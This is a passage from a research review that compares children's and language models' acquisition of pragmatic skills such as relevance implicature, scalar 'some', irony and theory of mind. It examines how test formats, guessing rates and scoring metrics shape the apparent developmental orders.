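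Siegal and colleagues left out the questions about informativeness, on which the eight children scored 58 percent, because earlier work had suggested that their context could be ambiguous. For example, "in a cup" is an odd answer to a question about tea, but it could make sense from someone who dislikes mugs. Without the informativeness norm, the models trained on up to 100 million words still correlate with the eight children at 0.95, but with only four norms, a random order would do that well one time in 12.

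*Children's and Adults' Sensitivity to Gricean Maxims* (Panzeri and Foppolo, 2021) used a different task and found a different pattern. Preschoolers, schoolchildren and adults judged statements by choosing one of three responses. All the age groups penalized violations of Quantity and Relation more heavily than violations of Manner.

The small models and the eight children both had more trouble judging how much to say than judging whether an answer was true or relevant, and the Japanese six-year-olds had the same trouble with redundancy. This modest resemblance makes these norms worth testing in more models, but it is not enough to suggest that models and children learn them in the same way.

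### Noticing an odd answer

Even the shared difficulty with Quantity may have different causes. The RoBERTa model trained on up to 10 million words chose the sensible answer only 33 percent of the time for informativeness and 36 percent for redundancy. A model insensitive to the norms would score about 50 percent, so something must have biased this one towards the silly answers. Askari and colleagues suggest that a phrase like "in a cup" may contain more frequent words or combinations of words. If so, the low ranks for Quantity partly reflect how common the words in the silly answers are. Word frequency is unlikely to explain why a child chooses the wrong puppet.

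The two groups also answered different questions. The children had to say which answer was silly, while the models' scores show which answer was more likely to follow. Someone who has read a lot of small talk could predict that people usually praise a dress and still have no view on whether "I hate it" is rude.

The norms seem to match the three kinds of implied meaning, since relevance implicatures involve Relation, "some" involves Quantity, and irony usually involves an obvious breach of Quality. But the children's results don't show that relevance implicatures come before "some", because this test only requires the first step, noticing that an answer is odd. A child gets full credit for noticing that "I know your name" is an odd answer, even though it has no implied meaning to work out.

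Children can notice that a statement is false without understanding that it is ironic. The eight children made no mistakes about truthfulness, but Chinese six- and seven-year-olds recognized ironic criticism less than half the time. A model's success on the truthfulness items is therefore weak evidence that it understands irony.

A ranking of difficulty also doesn't show the order in which abilities emerge. Okanda and colleagues come closer to showing that order in children, because they tested three ages. The four-year-olds performed at chance on every norm. The five-year-olds were above chance on informativeness, truthfulness, relevance and avoiding ambiguity (a norm the researchers had added). The six-year-olds were also above chance on avoiding redundancy and on politeness.

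The small models were trained on only two amounts of text. With up to 10 million words, they averaged no better than chance on the two Quantity norms, and with up to 100 million they averaged eight or nine points above chance. This could mean that sensitivity to Quantity emerges after sensitivity to truth and relevance. But GPT-2 already scored 59 percent on both Quantity norms with the smaller amount, only two points below its score for truthfulness, while RoBERTa was still close to chance on both with the larger amount. All five abilities may also have started to improve at the same time but at different speeds, as grammatical skills did in the 48 copies of GPT-2.

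Askari and colleagues also looked for signs that abilities separate as training data increases. Among the four models trained on up to 10 million words, scores for relevance and politeness had a correlation of 0.999. This correlation disappeared in the versions trained on more data. Askari and colleagues suggest that more data lets models distinguish between kinds of pragmatic norm. That would be a kind of development, but each correlation comes from only four models, and two of them changing places could produce the whole effect.

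### Sarcasm and nested beliefs in 2023

The small models in that comparison can barely hold a conversation. In *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2023) compared schoolchildren with much larger models, four of them base models and seven instruction-tuned, including the then-new GPT-4. The results are now mostly of historical interest, but they contain a clue about the order in which abilities emerge that newer results lack.

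Thirty-seven children aged seven and eight, from two schools in the Netherlands, read seven kinds of story known as the Strange Stories. In one, a girl who wanted a rabbit for Christmas unwraps a pile of books and says she is really happy with them. The children had to say whether this was true and why she said it. From easiest to hardest, the stories cover a lie, pretend play, a practical joke, a white lie, a misunderstanding, sarcasm and a double bluff, in which someone tells the truth expecting the listener to disbelieve it.

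The children's scores fell as the stories got harder, while the models' scores fell much less. GPT-4 was close to perfect throughout. Base models mostly did worse than the children on the earlier stories and better on the hardest ones, which suggests that sarcasm isn't especially hard for models compared with, say, a white lie. If the same things were hard for models as for children, a weak model's scores should decline along with the children's, only at a lower level. Van Duijn and colleagues point to the irony, jokes and misunderstandings in the books and forums that models train on, which fits the exposure explanation for why children understand irony late.

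The models had more trouble with false-belief stories, which the same children also did. In one, about an ice-cream truck, they had to work out what one character thinks another believes about the truck's location. Most of the larger models beat the children when the story involved one person's belief, but only GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did when it involved beliefs about beliefs. When van Duijn and colleagues replaced that story with a completely new one of the same kind, even those two scored well below the children, but rewriting the Strange Stories barely changed the larger models' scores. The Australian children had come to understand sarcasm after false belief, whereas these models seem to have handled stories with sarcasm more reliably than they tracked beliefs.

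The children's scores were easy to beat, however. They averaged only 45 percent on the simple false-belief story, which most children of that age pass in other experiments. They had to read the stories on a screen and type their answers, and two of the three points for each story were for the explanation. So a child who correctly typed where Sally would look but didn't explain why got only one point. When a model outscores these children, it may just be better at writing. Van Duijn and colleagues also helped the base models by giving them the correct answer before asking them to explain it.

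A second group of 36 children, aged nine and ten, judged statements about nested beliefs, such as "Helen thought Sam did not believe that she knew the location" of a shop. They also judged statements of similar complexity that only required remembering facts. Their scores for beliefs dropped between the first and second level of nesting and stayed low, while their memory for facts mostly remained good. Nearly all the models did worse than the children, but GPT-4 did better than them beyond the second level. Unlike the children, Flan-T5, one of the smallest models, improved as the nesting got deeper. This improvement may be luck, since the test had only ten belief questions.

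### The same stories for reasoning models

The Strange Stories have since become too easy for language models. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave them to GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini and Claude, which they tested with and without thinking. They recruited no new children. All the models got full marks on the first five kinds of story. The only errors were on sarcasm and double bluff, where the scores were as follows.

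| Model | Sarcasm | Double bluff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, with thinking | 83 | 83 |
| Claude, without thinking | 100 | 67 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 100 | 83 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 100 | 100 |
| Grok-3-mini | 83 | 100 |

These two kinds of story were the hardest for the children. If models had trouble with two of the seven kinds for reasons unrelated to what children find hard, those two would match the children's hardest two only one time in 21. So the match might be real, which would mean sarcasm is still slightly harder for models than a lie or a misunderstanding.

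The scores come from very few answers, though. A score of 83 means the model lost one point out of six, and Claude and Grok, the only two models that lost a point on sarcasm, lost it on the same story. In that story, a father asks his son to clean the kitchen. The boy decides to clean inside the cabinets too, and a bag of flour falls out and bursts. The father walks in and says, "Wow, everything is so clean now!" Both models considered sarcasm but answered that the father was looking at the clean part of the room and hadn't noticed the flour yet.

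Children first misunderstand irony in a similar way, by thinking the speaker is mistaken. But the models had produced the ironic reading and rejected it. De Haan and colleagues concede that the models' alternative makes some sense, although anyone who pictured the kitchen would realize that the father could hardly miss the mess.

All the errors on double bluff also came from one story. In it, a clever child playing hide-and-seek wants to avoid being found immediately. He considers a tree and a shed, which offers better cover. He realizes that the shed is the obvious choice but hides there anyway. The expected explanation is that he is bluffing, but the models answered that he wanted the better cover. One awkward story of each kind is weak evidence that models do poorly on sarcasm and double bluff.

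The other stories don't provide much evidence about order either, because the models scored 100 percent on all of them. The newer models may also have seen the stories before, because van Duijn and colleagues posted their materials online in 2023. De Haan and colleagues noticed that models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that the task was a classic false-belief test.

De Haan and colleagues therefore wrote 14 new questions based on small changes that had led GPT-3 to answer wrongly. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. When run without thinking, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, then corrected itself when asked why. With thinking, it got full marks on ten of the 14 questions and none on the other four. In one of those four, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while he is out. Claude answered that Adu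 would look on the chest, as in the usual story. They count this as wrong, presumably because the flower is now in plain view. Every model, including GPT-5, failed that question.

No children have answered these altered questions, so it is unclear whether a seven-year-old would do better. But the results show that a perfect score on the original stories guarantees little. De Haan and colleagues believe thinking makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, and doubt that it gives them a new way of reasoning about minds. If they are right, the part of the improvement since 2023 that comes from thinking isn't a new developmental stage.

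### A child irony experiment in two languages

*Pragmatic Reasoning for Irony Detection With Large Language Models* (Berg, Pilán and colleagues, 2025) adapted an existing experiment on children's understanding of irony to test ordinary and reasoning models in English and Norwegian. Ingrid Lossius Falkum co-wrote both this paper and the earlier *Irony and Perspective-Taking in Children*, in which Norwegian children chose between a happy and an angry face.

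The models mostly recognized the irony but did worse in Norwegian, which Berg and colleagues attribute to problems with translation. If they are right, the wording of the stories caused the gap, not a weaker grasp of irony. An experimenter who tested only in Norwegian could have placed irony later in a model's development than one who tested only in English.

The same problem affects the comparison with children. A Norwegian six-year-old hears irony in the language she knows best, while a model usually trains on far more English than Norwegian. The fairest comparison might therefore be with a model reading the story in English, though that isn't quite the same test. Berg and colleagues studied only irony, so their results can't show whether models that recognize it had already learned to understand relevance or "some".

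## Experiments that change the test format

The age at which children seem to understand "some" can shift by six years or more depending on how an experimenter asks about it. That is longer than the usual sequence, which spans only three years, with relevance at three, "some" at five and irony at six. Language models are just as sensitive to the test format, and their easiest and hardest inferences can switch depending on whether they pick an answer or write one.

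### Giraffes, marbles and strawberries

The highest age estimate for "some" comes from Noveck (2001), who asked children aged eight to ten (seven to eight, according to Janssens and colleagues) whether they agreed with sentences such as "Some giraffes have long necks". This is literally true, but all giraffes have long necks, so anyone who reads "some" as "not all" should reject it. *Some Pieces Are Missing* (Eiteljoerge, Pouscoulous and Lieven, 2018) reports that the children accepted such sentences 89 percent of the time and adults 41 percent. A child who performed like the adults would therefore still accept about two in five.

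Janssens and colleagues gave 34 Belgian seven-year-olds this kind of sentence and two tasks about marbles in boxes. The children gave the "not all" answer 94 percent of the time when they had to add or remove marbles, 91 percent when they judged a puppet's description of the boxes, and 69 percent when they judged sentences about things like giraffes. They knew the facts behind the sentences, since they got 94 percent of the control sentences right, but they had to recall those facts before "some" could seem odd. In the marble tasks, the marbles were in front of them.

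Even 69 percent is far above the 11 percent that Noveck's figure implies, although the sentences were very similar and the children were nearly the same age. The Belgian children judged the giraffe sentences last, and the 24 earlier requests and statements about all, some or none of the marbles may have alerted them to the contrast.

Papafragou and Musolino (2003) tried to raise five-year-olds' scores by training them to notice clumsy descriptions, such as a puppet calling a dog "a little animal with four legs", and then telling them stories in which it mattered whether a character had finished the whole job. The children rejected "some" more often than without this help. The training may have worked partly by clarifying the task. A child judging whether a puppet is right must decide if a true but weak statement counts as right, which the usual instructions leave unclear.

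Katsos and Bishop (2011) let children reward a speaker with a small, medium or large strawberry. *Social Context Modulates Tolerance for Pragmatic Violations* (Sikos, Kim and Grodner, 2019) reports that children aged five to six and adults both gave underinformative statements a smaller reward than fully informative ones and a bigger reward than false ones. When they could only answer right or wrong, children of that age accepted underinformative statements. Katsos and Bishop concluded that children notice when a statement is underinformative but tolerate it more than adults do.

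Sikos and colleagues think that noticing that "some" is underinformative involves precisely the steps of a scalar implicature. This claim is slightly too strong. A child who thinks "all" would have been a better word has compared the two words, but she may just think the speaker put it badly, without concluding that he believes "not all".

To find out whether tolerance also affects adults, Sikos and colleagues asked them to tutor an imaginary eight-year-old named Bobby, who had written sentences like "Some parrots are birds". Each adult read either that Bobby was adorable, that he was obnoxious, or that his native language had no word for "some". When the adults could answer only "That's right" or "Not quite", they corrected the foreign Bobby more often than the obnoxious one. When they could give graded answers, the descriptions made no difference. This is good evidence that right-or-wrong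 answers depend on more than how a person understands "some". It is weaker evidence about tolerance, because the adults treated the adorable and the obnoxious Bobby alike, and the description of the foreign Bobby was close to an instruction to watch his quantity words.

Picture matching avoids the issue because the child never has to call anyone wrong. But its baseline differs from that of sentence judgment. A child who understands only the literal meaning of "some" will score zero when judging sentences, because she will accept every underinformative one. She will score about 50 percent when choosing between two pictures that both fit the literal meaning.

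Correcting for guesses lowers Wilson and Katsos's picture scores from 56 to 12 percent for children under four and from 82 to 64 percent at five. The Belgian children who judged the marbles rejected "some" 20 percent of the time at three and 78 percent at five. So pictures don't seem to reveal the ability earlier than judgments about marbles do, although the raw picture scores suggest it.

The table sets the methods side by side.

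| What the child does | Result for "some" | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Judges general facts | 11% "not all" at eight to ten | Noveck |
| Judges a description of marbles | 78% "not all" at five | Janssens and colleagues |
| Rewards the speaker | Medium reward at five to six | Katsos and Bishop |
| Picks one of two pictures | 71% correct at four, or 42% after allowing for guesses | Wilson and Katsos |
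| Changes the boxes to fit a request | Nearly 70% "not all" at four | Pouscoulous and colleagues |
| Talks freely at home | First plausible uses before three | Eiteljoerge and colleagues |

If we count the inference from "some" to "not all" as acquired once half of children's answers are "not all", children acquire it by age four in the task where they handle boxes, but sometime after age ten in the task where they judge sentences about giraffes. Children could therefore acquire irony before or after this inference, depending on which task is used for the comparison.

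### A false order from two identical skills

Tests with different numbers of options can produce a developmental sequence out of nothing. Suppose a learner's grasp of "some" and of irony grows at exactly the same rate, from no items understood at the start to one more percent of the items each month. The test of "some" has two options per question and the test of irony has four. When the learner doesn't understand an item, it guesses. If *s* is the share of items it truly understands and *k* is the number of options, then

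score = *s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*.

Now set the pass mark at 60 percent for both tests:

- With two options, 0.60 = *s* + (1 − *s*)/2, so *s* = 0.20.
- With four options, 0.60 = *s* + (1 − *s*)/4, so *s* = 0.35/0.75 ≈ 0.47.

The learner passes the test for "some" after 20 months and the test for irony after 47. A researcher would report that "some" comes more than two years before irony, even though the learner understood both equally well throughout.

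Requiring scores better than chance, as many studies do, doesn't solve this. With 20 questions per test, a learner must answer 15 correctly to score convincingly above chance when each question has two options, but only 9 when it has four. Those scores correspond to true success rates of 50 and 27 percent, respectively. By this standard, the same learner acquires irony 23 months *before* "some".

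A fairer comparison converts each score into true success first, by rearranging the formula:

*s* = (score − 1/*k*)/(1 − 1/*k*).

In *PILAPS*, Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026) tested eight models in English and Mandarin on the short stories that Hu and colleagues had used, and on harder items based on dialogue. The items had two to five options. The table applies the formula to the models' average scores in English.

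| Task | Options | Score | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect requests, stories | 4 | 87 | 82 |
| Deceit, stories | 4 | 83 | 78 |
| Metaphor, stories | 5 | 76 | 70 |
| Coherence, stories | 2 | 74 | 49 |
| Flouted maxims, stories | 4 | 68 | 58 |
| Irony, stories | 4 | 66 | 54 |
| Humour, stories | 5 | 61 | 52 |
| Indirect yes-or-no replies, dialogue | 2 | 70 | 41 |
| Irony, dialogue | 4 | 54 | 39 |

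Judging whether two sentences form a coherent story falls from fourth place among the seven story tasks to last. The last two rows matter more here because they compare indirect replies, such as Barb's "I have to work", with irony. Indirect replies lead irony by 16 points, which looks like the order found in children, but the correction reduces that lead to less than two points. In Mandarin, the lead falls from 18 points to under four.

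The correction is flawed because it assumes that a model guesses at random when it doesn't understand an item. More than 84 percent of the errors on the irony stories were literal interpretations, compared with about a third if models had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. A model that always chooses the literal option when it misses the irony gets no points by luck, so its raw score needs no correction. The true success rate for irony in the stories therefore lies between 54 and 66 percent. Researchers could narrow this range by reporting how often a model picks each wrong option.

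### The same items in several formats

If a ranking reflects the inferences themselves, it should survive a change in how the model answers. Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust*, checked this with Hu and colleagues' stories and four models. They scored every item in five ways, of which three are common in other studies:

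- The model writes an answer freely, and a person marks it right or wrong.
- The researcher calculates how probable the model finds the full wording of each option.
- The model sees labelled options, and the researcher calculates how probable it finds each label.

Scoring options by the probability of their full wording favors short options made of common words, which are probable regardless of the story. Researchers can correct for this by averaging over the words or by comparing each option's probability with and without the story, but the two corrections can select different answers.

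Labels gave the best results for three of the four models, and free answers were slightly better for the fourth. With text-davinci-002, the best of the three methods varied with the kind of implied meaning, so the choice of method affected which kinds looked hard. Tsvilodub and colleagues also thought that the method mattered more for the weaker models. That is a problem for research on developmental order, which depends on small models and early checkpoints.

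A Korean experiment shows the clearest change in ranking. In *Pragmatic Competence Evaluation of Large Language Models for the Korean Language*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2024) wrote 120 items, 30 for each of Grice's maxims, and tested five models on them in two formats. The models first chose from four options, then described the speaker's meaning in their own words. Three experts graded the descriptions. In one Quality item, Cheol-su is practising the violin and Yeong-hee says, "My dog plays it better." In one Relation item, a visitor asks why there are so many tangerines in the kitchen, and Cheol-su replies that his uncle lives on Jeju Island, which is famous for them. The table gives the average over the five models.

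| Maxim | Four options | Own words |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 73 | 68 |
| Quantity | 61 | 72 |
| Manner | 54 | 67 |
| Relation | 50 | 78 |

When open questions replace the answer options, Relation goes from last to first and Quality from first to third. The change affects the two maxims closest to relevance implicature and irony, though Manner does poorly in both formats. A researcher who used only the options would conclude that models find relevance much harder than remarks like the one about the dog, the opposite of what one would expect from children. With open questions, the models appear to follow the children's order.

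Park and colleagues have a convincing explanation. The literal option for the violin remark is that a dog plays the violin better than Cheol-su, which is absurd and easy to reject. The literal option for the tangerines would be that his uncle lives on Jeju Island, which is true. So the options make Quality easier and Relation harder, for reasons that have little to do with either inference. GPT-3.5 scored 29 percent on Relation with four options, close to guessing, and 68 when it answered freely. (The experts gave partial credit, so the two columns aren't on quite the same scale. The change in ranking is safer evidence than the general rise.)

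The answer options also affected which mistakes the models made. When the models chose from a list, the most common mistake for all five was to take the remark literally, but when they wrote their own answers, it was to understand the situation and miss the implied meaning. Young children's literal answers are one of the main reasons for comparing weak models with young children, but the models in this experiment gave literal answers partly because the test listed them as options.

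Open questions can be harder than multiple-choice ones. *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* describes the experiment with dialogue from a Chinese sitcom, in which most models could pick the implied meaning from a list but failed to produce it. *DRInQ* (2026) presents its multiple-choice test as a minimum check to use alongside written answers, partly because a fixed list can leave out other reasonable interpretations.

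The test format can move a model's score on "some" from one end of the scale to the other. In *Neither True nor False*, Nakshbandi, An and colleagues (2026) gave seven models with seven to nine billion parameters a close equivalent of Noveck's task. All five hearts on a card are red, and the model has to say whether "Some of the hearts were red" is true, false or neither. None of the models ever rejected the sentence. In Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues' test, where the question was whether "not all" was true, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 with about 70 billion parameters got every item right without seeing the remark. Smaller models from the same two families were among the seven that always accepted "some".

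Neither result is much evidence about whether these models can draw the inference. The first prompt told the models to act as a strict logician, which in effect asked for the literal reading. A strict logician has no reason to choose the third answer, "neither", so it doesn't serve the same purpose as Katsos and Bishop's medium strawberry. In the second test, the models evidently didn't need the speaker to answer. Test format can even reverse the effect of thinking, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in *Entertain, then Cancel*.

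Comparison seems to help both children and models. Five-year-olds who accept a sentence with "some" when they judge it alone usually prefer the one with "all" when they can choose between the two. Cho's models also did much better when they compared two conclusions than when they judged one, but their improvement may only reflect the fact that the right answer was always in the same position.

### Familiar items and missing voices

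A model's training data may include the test items, which could distort the developmental order because some items are far better known than others. "Some" implying "not all" is the textbook case of scalar implicature, and papers that quote a test sentence usually explain the answer in the next line, whereas an indirect remark about tangerines has no such literature. A model could therefore seem to acquire "some" early because its training data included descriptions of the experiments.

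Cao and colleagues' results allow a rough check on whether the models had memorized the answers. The English stories had been public for about three years, while the Mandarin versions were new adaptations, with names, places and idioms changed where necessary. If the models had mainly memorized answers, they should have done worse in Mandarin. The four Chinese models averaged 74 percent in English and 77 in Mandarin, so memorized answers don't seem to explain their scores, unless they recognized the stories in translation. The three Llama models fell from 65 percent to 50, but they were trained on much less Chinese, so the drop could come from either memorized English answers or weaker Chinese.

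Training on the source doesn't guarantee success either. The humour items based on dialogue came from *The Big Bang Theory*, whose scripts are online, and the right answer was always the original punchline. The models still averaged 42 percent in English, compared with 66 percent for native speakers. Cao and colleagues had changed the characters' names and shortened the scenes, which probably made the source harder to recognise.

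Familiarity with a *type* of test is harder to remove. When Park and colleagues asked LDCC-Solar, a Korean model, to explain a remark in its own words, it often wrote a list of options and then chose one. They suspect that its developers had tuned it too closely to multiple-choice benchmarks. It beat GPT-3.5 by nine points when given options but lost by four without them. Exposure to a type of test can change which of two models looks more advanced, even if neither has seen the test items.

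Written tests also remove the speaker's voice. This should matter most for irony, since the meaning of "great job" may depend more on tone than that of "I have to work". If so, a written test could make irony seem to emerge late in a model that would have understood it in speech. The evidence from children is mixed. The Finnish ten-year-olds, who read their stories, did much worse than the Chinese ones, who heard voices and saw pictures, but tone alone made no difference to the Norwegian children's choices.

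Test stories also compensate for the missing voice by stating the facts. If the text says that the children are fighting in the back of the car, a reader can tell without hearing their father that he probably doesn't find it pleasant. Models also learn irony largely from writing meant for readers, so the missing voice probably hinders a model less than it hinders a ten-year-old who has mostly met irony in conversation. This is another reason not to compare their scores directly.

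### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of the sharp rises in scores that can look like new developmental stages as models grow come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a correct answer is five symbols long and a model gets each symbol right with probability *p*. If only a perfect answer counts, its score is *p*⁵. As *p* improves steadily from 0.50 to 0.80 to 0.95, the score rises from 3 to 33 to 77 percent. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models credit for nearly correct sums, most of the apparent jump in arithmetic disappeared. They also found that over 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported for BIG-bench involved one of two all-or-nothing measures, exact match or multiple choice.

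Multiple choice is the standard format for pragmatics, and it can hide progress in a similar way. For example, on an irony item with four options, a small model might give the right answer a probability of 10 percent and the literal one 70 percent. A medium model might give them 30 and 50 percent, and a large model 50 and 30. The right answer gains 20 points at each step, but the item is scored 0 for the small and medium models and 1 for the large one. The average score across a whole test can still rise gradually if some items are much easier than others, but if the items are variations on one template, models may start getting them all right at nearly the same size.

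The jump in Hu and colleagues' scores above a billion parameters might therefore reflect a gradual improvement. A measure that uses the models' probabilities, such as the Brier score, would help to settle this. The Brier score takes the squared difference between the probability a model gives each option and the correct value (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), then adds these up. Schaeffer and colleagues found that sudden improvements in Google's LaMDA models became gradual when they scored multiple-choice tasks this way.

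One good reply to this argument comes from Jason Wei, first author of *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, who answered that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones people care about. For example, a model that gives 45 percent probability to the ironic reading of a compliment and 50 percent to the literal one will still respond as if the compliment were sincere. His paper had already reported that, on several tasks, the probability of the right answer improved in small models whose accuracy was still near chance. The two sides therefore agree on some of the facts but disagree about what counts as an ability.

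Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, raised a more serious objection. They compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tests of knowledge and arithmetic, scores stayed at chance until the models' text prediction reached a certain level, then climbed. The same pattern appeared with smooth measures such as the Brier score, so some jumps are probably real. But none of these tests involved implied meaning, so it remains unclear whether models' understanding of irony also shows a real jump.

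Whichever side of the argument is right, it is still hard to determine which ability develops first. If models' understanding of irony and "some" both improve gradually, neither emerges at a definite point, and "earlier" can only mean that one is ahead of the other at a given time. Comparing them requires a common scale, but neither accuracy nor Brier scores are on the same scale across two-option and four-option tests.

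### Which parallels survive

The best-supported developmental order is that children understand ad hoc implicatures before those from "some". Horowitz and Frank gave children the same three book covers to choose from for both, so neither guessing nor tolerance can explain the gap. But the experiments that test models on relevance, "some" or irony leave out ad hoc implicature, so they provide no model results to compare with this finding.

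The best-supported ranking in models is indirect requests before irony. Both tasks used stories with four options, so the chance of guessing correctly was the same. Cao and colleagues report 16 comparisons for the stories, from eight models in two languages, and models did better on requests in 14 of them. The reason for the gap is less certain. Models understood many of Hu and colleagues' requests even without the stories, which may be because the wording was familiar.

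Models do not consistently show a more general order in which relevance comes before irony. In Korean, the order changes with the test format. Flouted maxims include remarks that only make sense once the listener sees their relevance. On Cao and colleagues' stories, models scored almost three points higher on flouted maxims than on irony in English, but seven points lower in Mandarin. Bernicot and colleagues' evidence for this order in children came from a single format with two endings to choose from, so different guessing rates can't have produced it, but the sarcastic items may have involved an extra step.

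The only remaining evidence that children master relevance inferences before inferences from "some" is that the relevance items were easier in one picture task, and the control items in that task showed a similar gap. Models tend to show the opposite order, but this isn't good evidence of a sequence either, because they can get the "some" items right without the remark.

Across test formats, neither children nor models show a consistent order between interpreting "some" as "not all" and understanding irony. Children's rate of "not all" interpretations ranges from 11 percent among eight- to ten-year-olds judging sentences about giraffes to about 90 percent among five-year-olds moving marbles.

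## What a sequence would let forecasters predict about intent understanding

Suppose a company wants an assistant that can handle customers' complaints, many of them sarcastic. Its current model passes tests of relevance implicature and of whether "some" implies "not all", but does poorly on irony. If models developed the way children do, the company could expect irony to come next and a general understanding of what people intend to come later. It could plan for this without testing irony.

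The forecast depends on three premises. Models must acquire the abilities in a stable order. The abilities must have shared causes, because otherwise progress in reading "some" as "not all" would be no reason to expect progress on irony. The tests must also predict performance in real use, since the company wants to know how well a model will understand customers' letters rather than test stories with four answer options.

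### Scoring the child order as a forecast from 2023

A forecaster who trusted the child order in 2023 would have made the predictions in the left-hand column.

| Prediction | What models did by 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance before "some" | 26 of 28 model settings did better on "some" than on invented conversations (Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues) | Wrong, but the "some" items hardly required an inference |
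| "Some" before irony | No common test, and many models read "some" more literally when they think | Can't be scored |
| Relevance before irony | Indirect requests were easier than irony in 14 of 16 comparisons, but flouted maxims gave mixed results | Right for requests |
| Irony, then intent in general | Reasoning models got nearly full marks on sarcasm stories, while large models fell well short of people on real phone calls | Wrong so far, on weak evidence |

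One of the three predictions about order was right, with a qualification. Coin tosses would get one and a half right on average. The forecaster also had a warning at the time, because GPT-4 was already closer to people on replies like "Some" than on replies like "I have to work".

A forecaster could have been mostly right without a theory of development by predicting that newer models would do better on all the story tests.

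Even if models acquired these skills in the same order as children, the order would be of limited use to forecasters because it doesn't show when each skill will appear. For example, knowing that grammar comes before false-belief stories wouldn't have let anyone predict that one OLMo 2 model would need at least twelve times as much training for the stories as for grammar. Children's ages don't help either, since nobody knows how many training tokens correspond to the year between understanding what "some" implies and understanding irony.

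### Whether progress on one ability should carry over

In the largest study of how pragmatic abilities are related in people, *Three distinct components of pragmatic language use*, Floyd, Jouravlev and colleagues (2025) gave 776 people about eight hours of tasks each and looked at which scores rose and fell together. The tasks formed three groups, which depended on social conventions, intonation, and causal reasoning from knowledge of the world. For intonation, MIT News' *When it comes to language, context matters* gives the example "I wanted blue and black socks", where stressing "black" implies that the black ones were forgotten.

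An earlier version of the paper, *A tripartite structure of pragmatic language abilities*, reports that three groups of abilities first appeared among 376 people on 18 tasks and largely reappeared among 400 others. It puts indirect requests and irony in the same group, social conventions, so people who are good at one tend to be good at the other. This makes indirect requests reasonable to watch when predicting irony.

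Barb's reply, "I have to work", is a less promising guide because it depends on everyday knowledge about work, so it seems closer to the world-knowledge group. If that's right, the step from relevance to irony crosses from one group to another.

The step from "some" to irony looks doubtful too. In *The Contribution of Grammar, Vocabulary and Theory of Mind*, Andrés-Roqueta and Katsos divide pragmatic skills into linguistic and social ones. As *Understanding indirect requests for information in high-functioning autism* explains the division, scalar implicatures require only language skills and basic knowledge of conversational norms, while social pragmatics also requires the listener to infer the speaker's mental state. Irony presumably falls under social pragmatics, so a learner could get very good at "some" without getting any closer to irony.

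These groupings describe how people differ from each other, not how they learn. Two skills could be separate in adults even though one helped the other develop in childhood. Another reason not to apply the human result directly to models is that the analysis controlled for IQ, which removes much of the variation in general ability between people. General ability accounts for most of the differences between models.

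*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed the scores of 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks covering knowledge, coding, long documents, instructions and work-like tasks. A single factor explained 74.5 percent of the variance the benchmarks shared, and release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in that factor (R² = 0.505). Because newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, relevance scores will predict irony scores even if the two abilities are otherwise unrelated. To show that relevance is informative about irony in particular, a forecaster has to show that relevance scores improve on a prediction from general ability alone.

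Zhu ran this kind of test on work-like benchmarks. With linear methods, several factors predicted a held-out benchmark better than one general factor did, reducing squared error by 0.037 (95 percent interval 0.019 to 0.055). With methods based on decision trees, the single factor did better. So there is probably some structure beyond general ability, but it's modest, and nobody has looked for it among pragmatic tests in this way.

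Training experiments are more direct evidence of shared causes. Sravanthi and colleagues trained three small models, with one to two billion parameters, to work out whether an indirect reply means yes or no. They then tested the models on presupposition (what a sentence takes for granted) and deixis (the use of words like "here" that depend on the situation), which they hadn't trained them on. Models trained on written explanations did 16.1 percent better than models trained only on the labels "yes" and "no".

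Both sets of models had practised implicature, but only one had practised explaining it. The gain may therefore come from learning to reason in writing, which would also help with many tasks that aren't pragmatic, rather than from one pragmatic ability helping others. The transfer tasks included neither irony nor "some", so the experiment didn't test the step that matters for the forecast.

### Filling in a missing learning curve

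Liu and colleagues got the most impressive result on predicting when skills appear, using the same models and tasks as in their study of the order of emergence. For each composite task, such as translating a French word into English and capitalizing it, they predicted the whole learning curve without using that task's scores.

They first gave a model example prompts for each task and recorded its internal activity at the point where it was about to answer. Averaging this activity over the prompts that the model got right produced a list of numbers for each task, known as a function vector. Tasks that the model handles in similar ways should have similar vectors. The predicted curve is then a mixture of the other tasks' curves:

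predicted accuracy at step *t* = Σ *wⱼ* × accuracy of task *j* at step *t*,

where the weights *wⱼ* come from how similar the vectors are and stay the same throughout training. Across nine models, the average R² for 26 held-out tasks ranged from 0.68 to 0.84. For capitalized French-to-English translation in one OLMo 2 model it was 0.99. In the opposite direction, English to French, it was only 0.51.

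This method estimates a task's accuracy at step *t* from the other tasks' accuracy at the same step, much as a teacher might estimate a student's missing exam mark from the marks of similar students who sat the same exam. Despite the word "predict", it can't forecast later accuracy, because a forecaster halfway through a training run would have no scores from the second half to combine.

The R² values also make the method look more accurate than it is. Liu and colleagues calculated them as squared correlations, which measure whether two curves have the same shape but not whether they have the same height. The average error in accuracy is more useful to a forecaster. It ranged from 7 to 20 percentage points when the mixture could include other composite tasks, and from 19 to 32 points when it could include only simple tasks. For the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the average error rose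 from 10 points to 24 under this restriction, even though R² rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.86.

Predicting irony from relevance and "some" would be more like the harder version, because the forecaster would have irony's supposed components but few tasks that closely resemble it. "RUNNING" has close relatives such as "CHILDREN", which involves nearly the same operations. Its parts are also known, whereas there is no agreement on what the parts of irony are.

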